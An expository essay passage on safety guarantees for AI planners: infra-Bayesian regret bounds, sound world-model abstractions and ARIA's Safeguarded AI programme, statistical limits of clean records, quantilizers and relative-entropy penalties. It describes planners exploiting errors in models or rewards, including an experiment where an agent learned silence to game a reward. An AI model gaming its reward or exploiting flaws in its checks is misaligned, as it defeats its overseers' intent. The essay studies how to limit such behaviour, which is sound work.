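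In the next game, the first arm paid out with a probability between 30% and 70% and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%, and both could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4 per step. Its worst-case regret is 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first arm. However, each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

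They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed what an agent will choose. The agent can take just a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box that contains $1. The closed box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the open one, and nothing otherwise. The agent made the best choice throughout, taking only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and both boxes when it was less accurate. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

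The last game had a trap. One arm paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the better arm could also cost 1,000 points. The reported regrets correspond to 100 pulls and a 1% chance of this catastrophe per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent took the worst case over safe and risky worlds, while each Bayesian agent had a prior probability that its world was risky. These are the results for Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the best expected result:

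| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The cautious agent did much better than a Bayesian with badly wrong expectations, but no better than one with accurate expectations. In mostly safe worlds, caution led to high regret because the agent settled on the worse arm. Always choosing the better arm results in 960 points of regret in a risky world, while always choosing the worse one results in 40 in a safe world. Caution therefore reduces average regret only if more than 4% of worlds are risky.

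These experiments didn't test a missing true world either. The badly wrong Bayesian still gave the true kind of world a probability of 1%, and the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses included both kinds. In the game with changing probabilities, the real values always stayed within the stated ranges. A test could set the second arm's real probability at 20%, below its supposed minimum of 40%, and the first arm's at 50%. The agent would keep choosing the second arm, because under its hypothesis past rewards don't help predict future ones, and it would earn half of what that hypothesis guaranteed.

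### Whether the set contains the worst case

Planning for the worst case in a set of hypotheses gives no protection against possibilities that the hypotheses wrongly rule out, and the real worst case may be one of them. It does protect against possibilities that the hypotheses leave open. For example, the hypothesis that a new feed could do anything allows for the feed being toxic, even if nobody has thought of toxins, but the hypothesis that it changes the harvest by at most 20% does not. The guarantee also counts only rewards that the agent can calculate from its actions and observations, so it doesn't cover harm that never shows up in them.

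An agent that plans for the worst case need not be paralysed by the possibility of having a stroke in the next few seconds. A partial hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that the limit holds. It then assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. This works if the set includes a hypothesis whose limit is both true and low enough to be useful.

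### The hot stove

Another objection is that the guarantee permits obviously foolish behaviour. Suppose an agent has learned that it always burns its hand and loses 1 point when it touches a hot stove. It also loses 10 points on each rainy day, but knows nothing about the weather. If it stays away from the stove, its hypothesis guarantees an average of at least −10 points per day, because it might rain every day. If it actually rains on half the days, an agent that touches the stove every day averages −6, well above the guarantee. The agent can therefore knowingly burn its hand every day without violating the bound, because the dry days make up for the burns.

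A tighter hypothesis can rule this out. If the set includes the true claim that the stove burns and that it rains on at most 55 of any 100 days, the guarantee rises to −5.5 and the agent can't touch the stove every day. But the weather might alternate between dry and wet spells, each twice as long as the one before. Any limit on rainy days in a fixed period would then eventually fail, unless it allowed rain every day. The guarantee would fall back to −10 unless the set contained some other true claim about the weather.

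One defence of the theory is that a sensible learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis implied a benefit. A rich enough set may always contain such a hypothesis, for example that touching the stove improves the weather, so occasional experiments may be unavoidable. A sensible algorithm would still make the foolish behaviour less likely in practice, but the regret bound doesn't require the algorithm to be sensible in this way. Ordinary learning guarantees have the same gap, as the policy that failed on the sequence 010101 showed.

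### Mistakes that can't be undone

Regret bounds also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose it must press one of two buttons. In one world, the left button brings the highest reward forever and the right button the lowest. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. No policy can do well in both worlds, so a set that contains both is not learnable. Partial hypotheses don't help, because each of these worlds is itself a fully specified hypothesis.

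Appel and Kosoy's results avoid the problem of irreversible losses by assuming repeated rounds or episodes that restart. Even the catastrophe in Aryal and colleagues' game only took away points and didn't end the game. A fish farm that loses all its stock to a toxin can't start again 50 million times. Infra-Bayesianism isn't designed to solve this problem, which ordinary learning theory also has. Cohen and Hutter's agent deals with it by deferring to a mentor.

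### Finding claims that are both true and useful

With partial hypotheses, the set only has to contain some useful claim that is true, rather than the true world itself. This requirement is much weaker than realizability, since "every even bit is 0" can be true in a world that no computer could simulate. People can also check a claim about familiar actions without understanding the rest of the world. For example, years of records can support the claim that the usual feed is worth at least 5.

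The farm has no such records for the additive. The safest hypothesis is that the additive could do anything, which is true but gives the planner no reason to buy it. To have a reason, the planner needs a hypothesis that limits how bad the additive's effects could be. If that limit is wrong, the guarantee can fail as it did with the three complete models.

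## Conservative models and how their soundness could be tested

One proposal is to have engineers build the hypothesis that limits how bad the additive could be. Their model has to include everything the real system can do, but it may include more, and it doesn't have to predict what the system will do. Engineers call such a model a *sound over-approximation*. No plan can turn out worse than the worst outcome that a sound model allows, so a single model gives coverage for every plan. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world models behind guaranteed safe AI to be conservative in this way wherever that is feasible.

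### A thermostat

Suppose the fish farm has a heated hatchery tank. Once an hour, a thermostat turns the heater on if the water is below 20 °C and off otherwise. The water warms by 0.5 to 1.5 °C in an hour with the heater on, and cools by 0.2 to 1 °C with it off. The model records only whole degrees, so 19.0 and 19.9 both count as 19.

With the heater on, water that starts the hour at 19-point-something ends it between 19.5 and 21.5, so the model has to allow 19, 20 and 21. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

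| Whole degrees now | Heater | Allowed an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | On | 19, 20 or 21 |
| 20 | Off | 19 or 20 |
| 21 | Off | 20 or 21 |

Every transition in the table ends in a state that is also in the table, so the water stays between 19 and 22 °C as long as the thermostat works. The model allows an impossible jump from 19.0 to 21.9 °C in an hour, but this only makes the guarantee's upper limit half a degree looser, since the real water never goes above 21.5 °C.

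To put this in symbols, let $F(x)$ be the set of states that the real system can reach in one step from state $x$. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the model's description of $x$, and let $G(a)$ be the set of descriptions that the model allows after description $a$. The model is sound if, for every state $x$,

$$\{\alpha(x') : x' \in F(x)\} \subseteq G(\alpha(x))$$

If the system has actions, this must hold for each of them. Dalrymple and colleagues define a *sound abstraction* more generally, with probabilities and with several possible descriptions of one state, but the idea is the same. The state reached by a real step must never have a description that the model rules out.

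The condition is about single steps, but it extends to whole histories because every real history can be matched in the model one step at a time. So if no history in the model reaches a forbidden state, no real history does either. The reverse isn't true, so a verifier that uses the model may reject plans that are safe.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if the approach worked. The farm examples here are illustrations.

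| Level | World model | Example on the fish farm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on old tank records |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts harvests |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people have made | Learned models that must give enough weight to a published model of oxygen |
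| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | The same models after biologists have checked every link |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A heating model derived from thermodynamics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "The thermostat never orders heat at a reading of 20 or more" |

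Level 5 avoids the coverage problem, but only because it includes no claim about consequences. The rule in the example relates the thermostat's input to its output, and a proof of it would still be correct if the sensor were not measuring the room's temperature. At level 3, soundness depends on the auditors, who may all overlook the same thing.

Only Level 4 requires a proof that the model is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories of physics are completely accurate in some domains, since effects such as quantum gravity seem irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would then also have to keep the system within those domains. They name the immense computation required as a main challenge. Measurement is another, because even with exact physical laws, predicting whether a molecule is toxic to fish would require facts about what fish cells contain.

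One system can combine levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker models of the people around it.

### Modelling people without predicting them

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest *nondeterminism* instead. The model lists things each person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to check the plan against all of them.

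Suppose a driverless car follows another car at 30 metres per second. It takes half a second to react and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The driver ahead may brake at any moment, for any reason, at up to 8 metres per second squared, which is about the limit for good tyres on a dry road. A gap of 34 metres is then always enough, and the calculation doesn't need to predict the driver's behaviour. If the model allowed the car ahead to stop instantly, the gap would have to be 90 metres. Adding possibilities to the model makes the guarantee safer, but it also makes the car less useful because it has to keep a larger gap.

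This works because tyres limit what a driver can do to the car behind. A similar limit is much harder to find for a chatbot, since people may do almost anything after reading a message. If the model allows every reaction, every message could lead to harm, so the verifier approves nothing. If it allows fewer, it contains a claim about psychology, and a capable system that searches for persuasive messages will tend to find exceptions to that claim.

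### The dispute over open-ended domains

One objection to screening synthetic DNA orders with a verifier is that nobody can model the harm a molecule might do. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data for such a simulation are also missing. In 2024 scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

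The standard reply is that a guarantee needs a model that is accurate but not necessarily exact. "The water will stay below 22 °C" can be true and provable without a map of the water's molecules. Similarly, a DNA synthesiser restricted to a list of sequences known to be harmless needs no simulation of the body, but the restriction would also block almost every new medicine. The objection then becomes that models of open-ended domains may be either unsound or too loose for a verifier to approve anything worth doing. A model that is too loose is at least safe, because the verifier rejects the plan.

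Defenders also point to useful simplifications. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest part was modelling the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball. Approximating this contact with three extra springs worked well enough for the robot to beat many human players. The example shows that a simplified model can be useful, but not that it is sound, because the approximation had no proven limit on its error.

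Dalrymple and colleagues add two general arguments. The first is that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This seems to prove less than they need, because such a system needs good predictions only for the plan it carries out, while a guarantee needs a bound for every plan that might pass the verifier. The system's knowledge might also exist only in a form that nobody can check. The second argument is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Writing assumptions down doesn't make them more likely to be true, but it has the real advantage of making omissions easier to find. A biologist could notice that a list of 30 assumptions has nothing about toxins, but would have little hope of noticing this in a neural network.

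The objections look strongest for human psychology, and some defenders accept that the method suits only some problems. Critics complain that defenders then use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general systems to argue that it is important. The complaint is fair if the same person makes both claims about the same system. It is not a reason to avoid using the method for thermostats, power grids or software.

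### Variables that the model lacks

Both sides agree that a proof is about a model. They disagree about whether anyone can know that the model is sound, which is a question about the world. The hatchery example shows that a correct proof can fail to protect the fish when the model is unsound.

Suppose the contacts in the heater's switch weld together, so the heater stays on when the thermostat orders it off. The table allows only cooling after "off", so the model is unsound. The engineers could change the model to allow warming of up to 1.5 °C an hour after either order, but it would then allow the temperature to rise without limit, and no thermostat would pass. They would do better to add a separate cut-off switch. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$ and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$. Two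 switches that each fail one time in a thousand would then fail together one time in a million. If both came from the same faulty batch, they could fail together as often as one time in a thousand.

Now suppose the switches work, but the heating element releases copper, which is poisonous to fish. The water stays between 19 and 22 °C as guaranteed, but the fish die. The model is sound for temperature and has no variable for copper.

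Dalrymple and colleagues try to exclude such cases in their Definition 3.1, which requires the world model to include all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification". A model without copper meets this requirement if the specification covers only temperature, but fails it if the specification requires living fish, because copper is then relevant. Nothing in the proof would reveal this failure, and the definition provides no way to check whether a model meets the requirement.

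For example, a proof that one program can't alter another's data normally assumes that memory keeps what the processor writes to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip over and over until electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on this attack when they warn that people have hacked formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs' models did not include.

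### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, initially led it. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its theory teams were to find ways to "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". Vanessa Kosoy's team was one of these, but its project has since closed. In April 2025, nine more teams began to look for quantitative safety guarantees in applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

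ARIA then cancelled the programme's plan to pay for a dedicated team to train AI systems that would use its tools, and moved the team's £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where it is now funding eight projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The earlier application projects continue to their scheduled end. One of them interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

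Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says the plan also changed because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such verifiers has become less likely. Work is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. For scientific models of epidemics and the climate, for example, the plan suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness, which would be useful, although a consistent model can still leave out the toxin.

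The clearest recent demonstrations also concern software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. In August 2026, the software verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, stops programs on 64-bit ARM processors from learning information without authorisation. Ammann mentions an earlier US military research programme in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

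Software is unusually well suited to proof, because people designed the processor and wrote down what each instruction should do. Even so, Proofcraft's result comes with a published list of assumptions. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that a proof depends on its model, its assumptions and whether the formal description matches the deployed system. When engineers verified the landing computer of NASA's Perseverance rover, the guarantee covered the computer's design but not the landing on Mars. One analysis attributes only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software.

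AI has made proofs much easier to produce, which removes one of the old objections. It has helped less with showing that a model of a fish farm, a market or a human reader is sound.

### Two worlds with the same data

It might seem that enough data would settle whether a model is sound. But suppose that two worlds, $e_1$ and $e_2$, are identical unless somebody uses the additive. In $e_1$ the plan with the additive is worth 8, and in $e_2$ it is worth −20. The farm has never used it. Every possible set of records $D$ then has the same probability in both worlds:

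$$P_{e_1}(D) = P_{e_2}(D)$$

Let $B(D)$ be the floor that some method calculates for the additive from these records. The method can be anything, from a single model to a thousand models with the max-min rule. If its floors are correct at least 95% of the time in every world, then $B(D)$ must be −20 or lower at least 95% of the time in $e_2$. The records have the same distribution in $e_1$, where the additive is harmless, so $B(D)$ is that low at least 95% of the time there too.

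A method that assumes nothing about the additive can therefore give only a useless guarantee for it. More records from the same routine or more computing power wouldn't help. A Bayesian planner may assign $e_2$ a low probability, but that comes entirely from its prior, because the records never change the odds between the two worlds.

The argument doesn't imply that the farm can know nothing about the additive. Chemists may have studied it, and other farms may have used it. But to apply their results, the farm has to assume that its own fish and water are similar enough to theirs.

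### What a clean record establishes

Data are more informative about plans that somebody has tried. If a plan fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After $n$ trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For example, after 300 nights without an oxygen crash, one can say with the same confidence that the nightly risk is below 1%.

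Dalrymple and colleagues would conclude from a driverless car's million safe test miles that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. That is a little generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without failure. Reaching 95% confidence takes three million safe miles. This kind of testing is impractical for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a farm's daily risk of disaster is below one in a million, 100 similar farms would have to run for about 82 years without a disaster.

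The bound also applies only to the policy that produced the record. Suppose 3,000 nights without a failure on the usual feed have bounded the nightly risk at 0.1%, and a new plan uses an untried feed one night in ten. Without further assumptions, the untried feed could fail every time, so the bound on the average nightly risk rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

Choosing a policy because of its clean record also weakens the bound. Suppose a farm tries 1,000 thermostat settings for 100 nights each, and each setting has a 5% chance of failing on any night. About six settings will have a clean record by luck, and the $3/n$ bound would wrongly put their failure rates below 3%. For the bound to hold for all 1,000 settings at once with 95% confidence, the 3 must be replaced by 9.9.

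Engineers can test soundness in the same way, by recording real transitions and checking that the model allows each one. One forbidden transition refutes the model, so soundness is easier to test than a list of exact probabilities. If $n$ independently sampled transitions all pass, then with 95% confidence the rate of violations is below about $3/n$ under the policy that produced them. But the test can find violations only in what the farm measures, which did not include copper. Checks made while a system is running have the same limitation.

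### Collecting data under the new plan

The natural remedy is to let the planner act, record what happens, refit the models to all the data and plan again. Ross and Bagnell's simulated helicopters learned to hover this way whichever data they started with. The method works because a planner that overrates a situation will go there and record what actually happens. The data then come to include the situations its plans produce, which reduces the mismatch factor that multiplied the model's error.

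Updating the models also limits the mistakes a search can cause. Suppose the farm can choose among 50 feeds, its models overrate ten of them, and one batch is enough to reveal a feed's true value. A planner that never updates its models may buy the most overrated feed forever, while one that updates after each batch makes at most ten such mistakes, however hard it searches. This limit assumes that the models can represent the observed results. The monopolist that modelled demand as a straight line kept collecting data at the prices it set, but never stopped overrating the high price.

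Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, offer a way to check an agent's implicit world model one transition at a time. They give the agent a choice between two goals, such as making an event happen exactly six times in nine attempts or exactly seven times. A competent agent picks six if each attempt succeeds less than 70% of the time. If it also prefers six to five, it is acting as though the probability is between 60% and 70%, and the method estimates 65%. They prove that with $n$ attempts, and an agent that falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction $\delta$ on such goals, the estimate differs from the true probability $p$ by at most

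$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

For 50 attempts and a $\delta$ of 5%, this is at most 2.5 percentage points.

A certificate of this kind covers only the transitions that somebody has checked. Lu and colleagues also prove that, on unchecked transitions, any model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour must differ non-trivially from the true one. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so somebody has to know it already. This means the procedure can be used to confirm that an agent understands the usual feed, but not to find out what an untried feed does.

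They also assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible harm. Learning from mistakes needs the same assumption. If one of the ten overrated feeds permanently poisons the farm's water, the planner discovers the mistake too late to benefit from it. The $3/n$ rule has a similar limit because it relies on past trials, and the first trial of an untried plan might be disastrous.

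Small trials help with some of this. The farm can give the additive to one isolated tank and risk 1% of its fish. If thirty tanks went 30 days without a death, the chance of a death in a similar tank over 30 days would be below about 10%. To extend the result to the whole farm, the planner has to assume that the toxin doesn't take 60 days to act and doesn't build up in water that all the tanks share. These assumptions about scale may be easier to check than the assumption about the additive that they replace.

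### Assumptions that reach beyond the data

Any guarantee about an untried plan needs an assumption that connects it to something people have observed. Assumptions about physical limits are the most dependable. Suppose the hatchery tank holds 1,000 litres and its heater has a maximum power of 2 kilowatts. Warming that much water by one degree takes about 4.2 megajoules, and the heater can supply 7.2 megajoules an hour, so it can't warm the tank by more than about 1.7 °C an hour. This limit holds even if the switch welds shut, and for any control software, including software not yet written. Water at 22 °C would need at least three hours to reach 28 °C, which gives a person time to unplug the heater.

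The farm can check the heater's rating with a meter, and physicists have tested the conservation of energy in far more varied conditions than any farm could. An energy balance can test the remaining assumption, that nothing else heats the water. If the measured heat going in matches the heat that warms the water or escapes, to within 1%, then the model is missing no net flow of heat larger than that, at least under the conditions of the test. Because energy is conserved, an unknown flow would create a mismatch, so this is one of the few tests that can reveal a missing channel nobody has thought of. It can't rule out missing sources of toxicity, because toxicity has no similar conservation law and a few grams of poison would not disturb the heat balance.

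*Smoothness* is a weaker assumption that applies more widely. It says that small changes in a plan have small effects. If the value changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the dose $x$, a test at dose $x_0$ gives a bound for doses nobody has tried:

$$V(x) \ge V(x_0) - L\,|x - x_0|$$

Suppose the farm has tested another additive at 0, 1 and 2 grams per kilo of feed, with values of 5, 7 and 8. With an $L$ of 3, a dose of 4 grams is worth at least 2. Any two results that differed by more than 3 per gram would refute this $L$, but the data can't confirm it. The steepest change so far was 2 per gram. If the fish's livers can break down only 3 grams, the value might fall to −20 just above that dose, and none of the three tests would have shown this.

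More tests at intermediate doses would narrow the gaps in which a threshold could go undetected, but they would not show what happens above the highest dose tested. To predict that, the farm would need to know how the fish process the substance and at what dose that process saturates. A theory of that process can be tested on other substances and other fish, including in experiments designed to refute it.

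People have come to trust theories in this way before. Every new bridge differs in some way from those already built. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But the engineers who developed that understanding could study collapsed bridges and then build new ones.

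## Needing less coverage by limiting search, horizon and reach

A planner whose first mistake may be irreversible can't count on learning from failure. One option is to accept that its models are incomplete and rely on them less. The planner can search less hard for high-scoring plans, stay close to what people already do, or always keep a way back to safety. These methods still need assumptions about people's habits or the next few hours, but those may be easier to check than a model of everything a plan could affect.

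### Choosing at random among good ordinary plans

A search for the plan with the highest worst-case score favours plans that benefit from errors all the models share. Jessica Taylor proposed a less demanding search, the *quantilizer*, which starts from a trusted distribution $\tau$ over plans. For a fish farm, $\tau(\pi)$ could be the probability that an experienced manager would choose plan $\pi$. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of $q$ under $\tau$. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under $\tau$. If $q$ is 1, it imitates the managers. As $q$ approaches 0, it comes closer to always choosing the best-scoring plan a manager might ever choose.

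Because the plans it keeps have a total trusted probability of $q$, the quantilizer divides their probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to 1. All other plans get zero. (If the cut-off falls within a plan's probability, that plan gets only part of its share.) No plan's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of $1/q$, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states in a lemma. Adding up over the set $B$ of all disastrous plans gives

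$$Q(B) \le \frac{\tau(B)}{q}$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. If a manager would cause a disaster with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes it with probability at most one in ten thousand. The models' scores don't appear in the bound, so it holds even if every model rates the disaster as the best plan available.

In the earlier example, ten models had independent errors on all but 100 of a million equally good plans, and the max-min planner almost always picked one of those 100. If the trusted distribution gives every plan the same probability, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks at random from the top 10,000 plans. About 63 of those 10,000 are from the group of 100, so it picks one of them only 0.6% of the time.

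The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the same limit for expected costs, which are at most $1/q$ times those of the trusted distribution. It also describes a planner that accepts any score above a threshold. Such a planner might reach the threshold by building a second planner that maximises, which a quantilizer would seldom do if people seldom do it.

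### When people's past choices can be trusted

Instead of coverage, the bound assumes that $\tau(B)$ is small. The farm's records can support this assumption if its managers have done the task many times. But by the $3/n$ rule, limiting the trusted risk to one in a million would take three million similar plans without a disaster. After 3,000 such plans, the limit on the trusted risk is 0.1%, so the limit for a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ is 10%.

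The records also have to come from circumstances similar to the current ones. If a supplier contaminates the usual feed, the managers' most ordinary plan becomes disastrous, and a quantilizer will imitate it. For a task that nobody has done before, there may be no trusted distribution.

Another limit is that the quantilizer treats rare good plans and rare disasters alike. To have a good chance of choosing a brilliant plan that managers would think of once in a million times, it needs a $q$ of about one in a million. The bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster is then 100%.

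Knowing that ordinary plans turn out well on average isn't enough either. Carey divides a plan's true value into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Suppose the hidden part averages at least $-k$ under the trusted distribution and is never above $c$. The quantilizer's average true value is then at least its average score minus

$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}$$

With $k = 0.1$, $q = 0.01$ and no hidden benefits, the most it can lose is 10. If plans can have hidden benefits of up to 5, the maximum loss rises to 505, because frequent small benefits could offset rare disasters in the average. If hidden benefits are unbounded, Carey shows that only pure imitation has a guarantee.

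Long tasks weaken the bound further. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ makes a new choice every night, each night multiplies the bound by ten. Suppose one night of heavy feeding is harmless, but the fish die if the feed stays in the top tenth of the managers' usual range for 20 nights in a row. If managers choose each night's amount independently, the chance of this is $10^{-20}$. With the quantilizer, it is certain to happen if the models favour more feed.

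Quantilizing once over whole 20-night plans would keep the chance below $10^{-19}$, but it would also lose most of the benefit. If each night's value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, quantilizing each night gains an average of 1.75 per night, compared with 0.39 per night for quantilizing over the whole plan. Quantilizing each night is acceptable when the danger comes from single actions. If the trusted risk is at most one in a million every night, the total risk over 20 nights with $q = 0.1$ is at most 0.02%.

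### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Developers of language models usually limit search more softly, by penalizing relative entropy from a reference model, with a penalty like the one Kwa and colleagues studied. In the notation above, the penalty limits $D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, which is large if the new policy often does things that the trusted policy seldom does. If the relative entropy is finite, the new policy never does anything that the trusted policy never does.

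A limit on relative entropy is weak against rare disasters. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a relative entropy of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but other policies at the same distance can be far more dangerous. The table compares them for a disaster with a trusted probability of one in a million. It also gives the best average value each limit allows, if the trusted plans' values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the scores are otherwise correct. Chi-squared divergence, $\sum_x \pi(x)^2/\tau(x) - 1$, is a stricter measure of distance.

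| Limit | Highest chance of disaster | Best average value |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 0.01% | 2.67 |
| Same chi-squared divergence as the quantilizer | 1% | 2.75 |
| Same relative entropy as the quantilizer | 38% | 3.03 |
| Best of a million plans drawn from the trusted distribution | 63% | 4.9 |

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that a relative-entropy penalty can be too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward, and that a chi-squared penalty would be more cautious. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows how to apply the chi-squared penalty by sampling answers and rejecting some, without retraining the model. It also proves that the best achievable reward depends on how much probability the original model gives to good answers. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), closeness to a reference limits only the change in the chance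 of exploiting errors, so that chance is small only if it is also small for the reference.

### Why closeness to an imitation is weaker

Nobody can write down a trusted person's policy, so the reference is usually a model that learned to predict what people do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that a policy can be close to such an imitation without being close to the person. Suppose a manager would never order the additive, but the imitation gives that order a 1% chance because the records don't rule it out. The manager's relative entropy from the imitation is only 0.01 nats. A planner that copies the imitation exactly has zero relative entropy from the imitation but infinite relative entropy from the manager.

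The paper's main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator $\xi$ that mixes all computable models of the person, with more weight on shorter programs. A planner maximises a utility function $U$ that its designers got slightly wrong. After a history $h$, a kind of event $E$ happens for the first time. Let $K(\cdot)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises something. Then for any target $v$ below the highest utility that the planner could expect, some policy $\pi$ exceeds the target while satisfying

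$$D(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \le K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d$$

in bits, where $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history and $d$ is a small constant.

The proof uses altered copies of models, as Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem does, but here the copies do harm. For every model of the manager, the imitator has a copy that behaves identically until $E$ happens and maximises $U$ from then on. The copy needs some extra code: $U$, a test for $E$ and a target number for the search. If this code takes 60 bits, the copies get at least $2^{-60}$ of the imitator's weight. As in that theorem, records from before $E$ can't reduce this share. A planner that starts to maximise after $E$ is therefore at most 60 bits away from the imitator over the rest of its life, which averages at most 0.00006 bits per action over a million actions.

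More data about the manager would help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer. The paper proves that this happens extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so the researchers ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate network scored how positive each reply was. Mixtral was also the reference, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats of relative entropy in total over each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

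With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half a point, and the empty turns left room for many more replies. The agent used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used almost no more. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing with less success. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

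Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model imitating them. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily switch an imitator to a simple pattern. The theorem also needs policies that earn nearly the highest reward to be simple in general. The experiment doesn't test this, because silence is simple for other reasons.

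### Imitators that can decline to act

The paper's remedy is an imitator that is pessimistic about what the person would do. It keeps a cautious set of models of the person, chosen by the same rule as the guardrail's, and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. Suppose one model assigns 90% to the manager choosing the usual feed and 10% to extra feed, and another assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator gives these actions 60% and 10%. With the remaining 30% probability, it declines to act and ideally asks a person for help.

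If the manager's true policy is in the cautious set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the manager does, so it gives zero probability to an additive the manager would never order. Lower reference probabilities can only increase the relative entropy, so any limit on the planner's relative entropy from the imitator also holds for its relative entropy from the manager.

This guarantee also needs realizability, but for the manager rather than the world. The set doesn't have to contain the manager's exact policy if, for every action, some model in it gives a probability no higher than the manager's. Meeting this condition may be easier than modeling fish biochemistry, since it requires knowing only that the manager doesn't buy untested feeds. The proposal is still theoretical because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. The researchers suggest an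 ensemble might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible.

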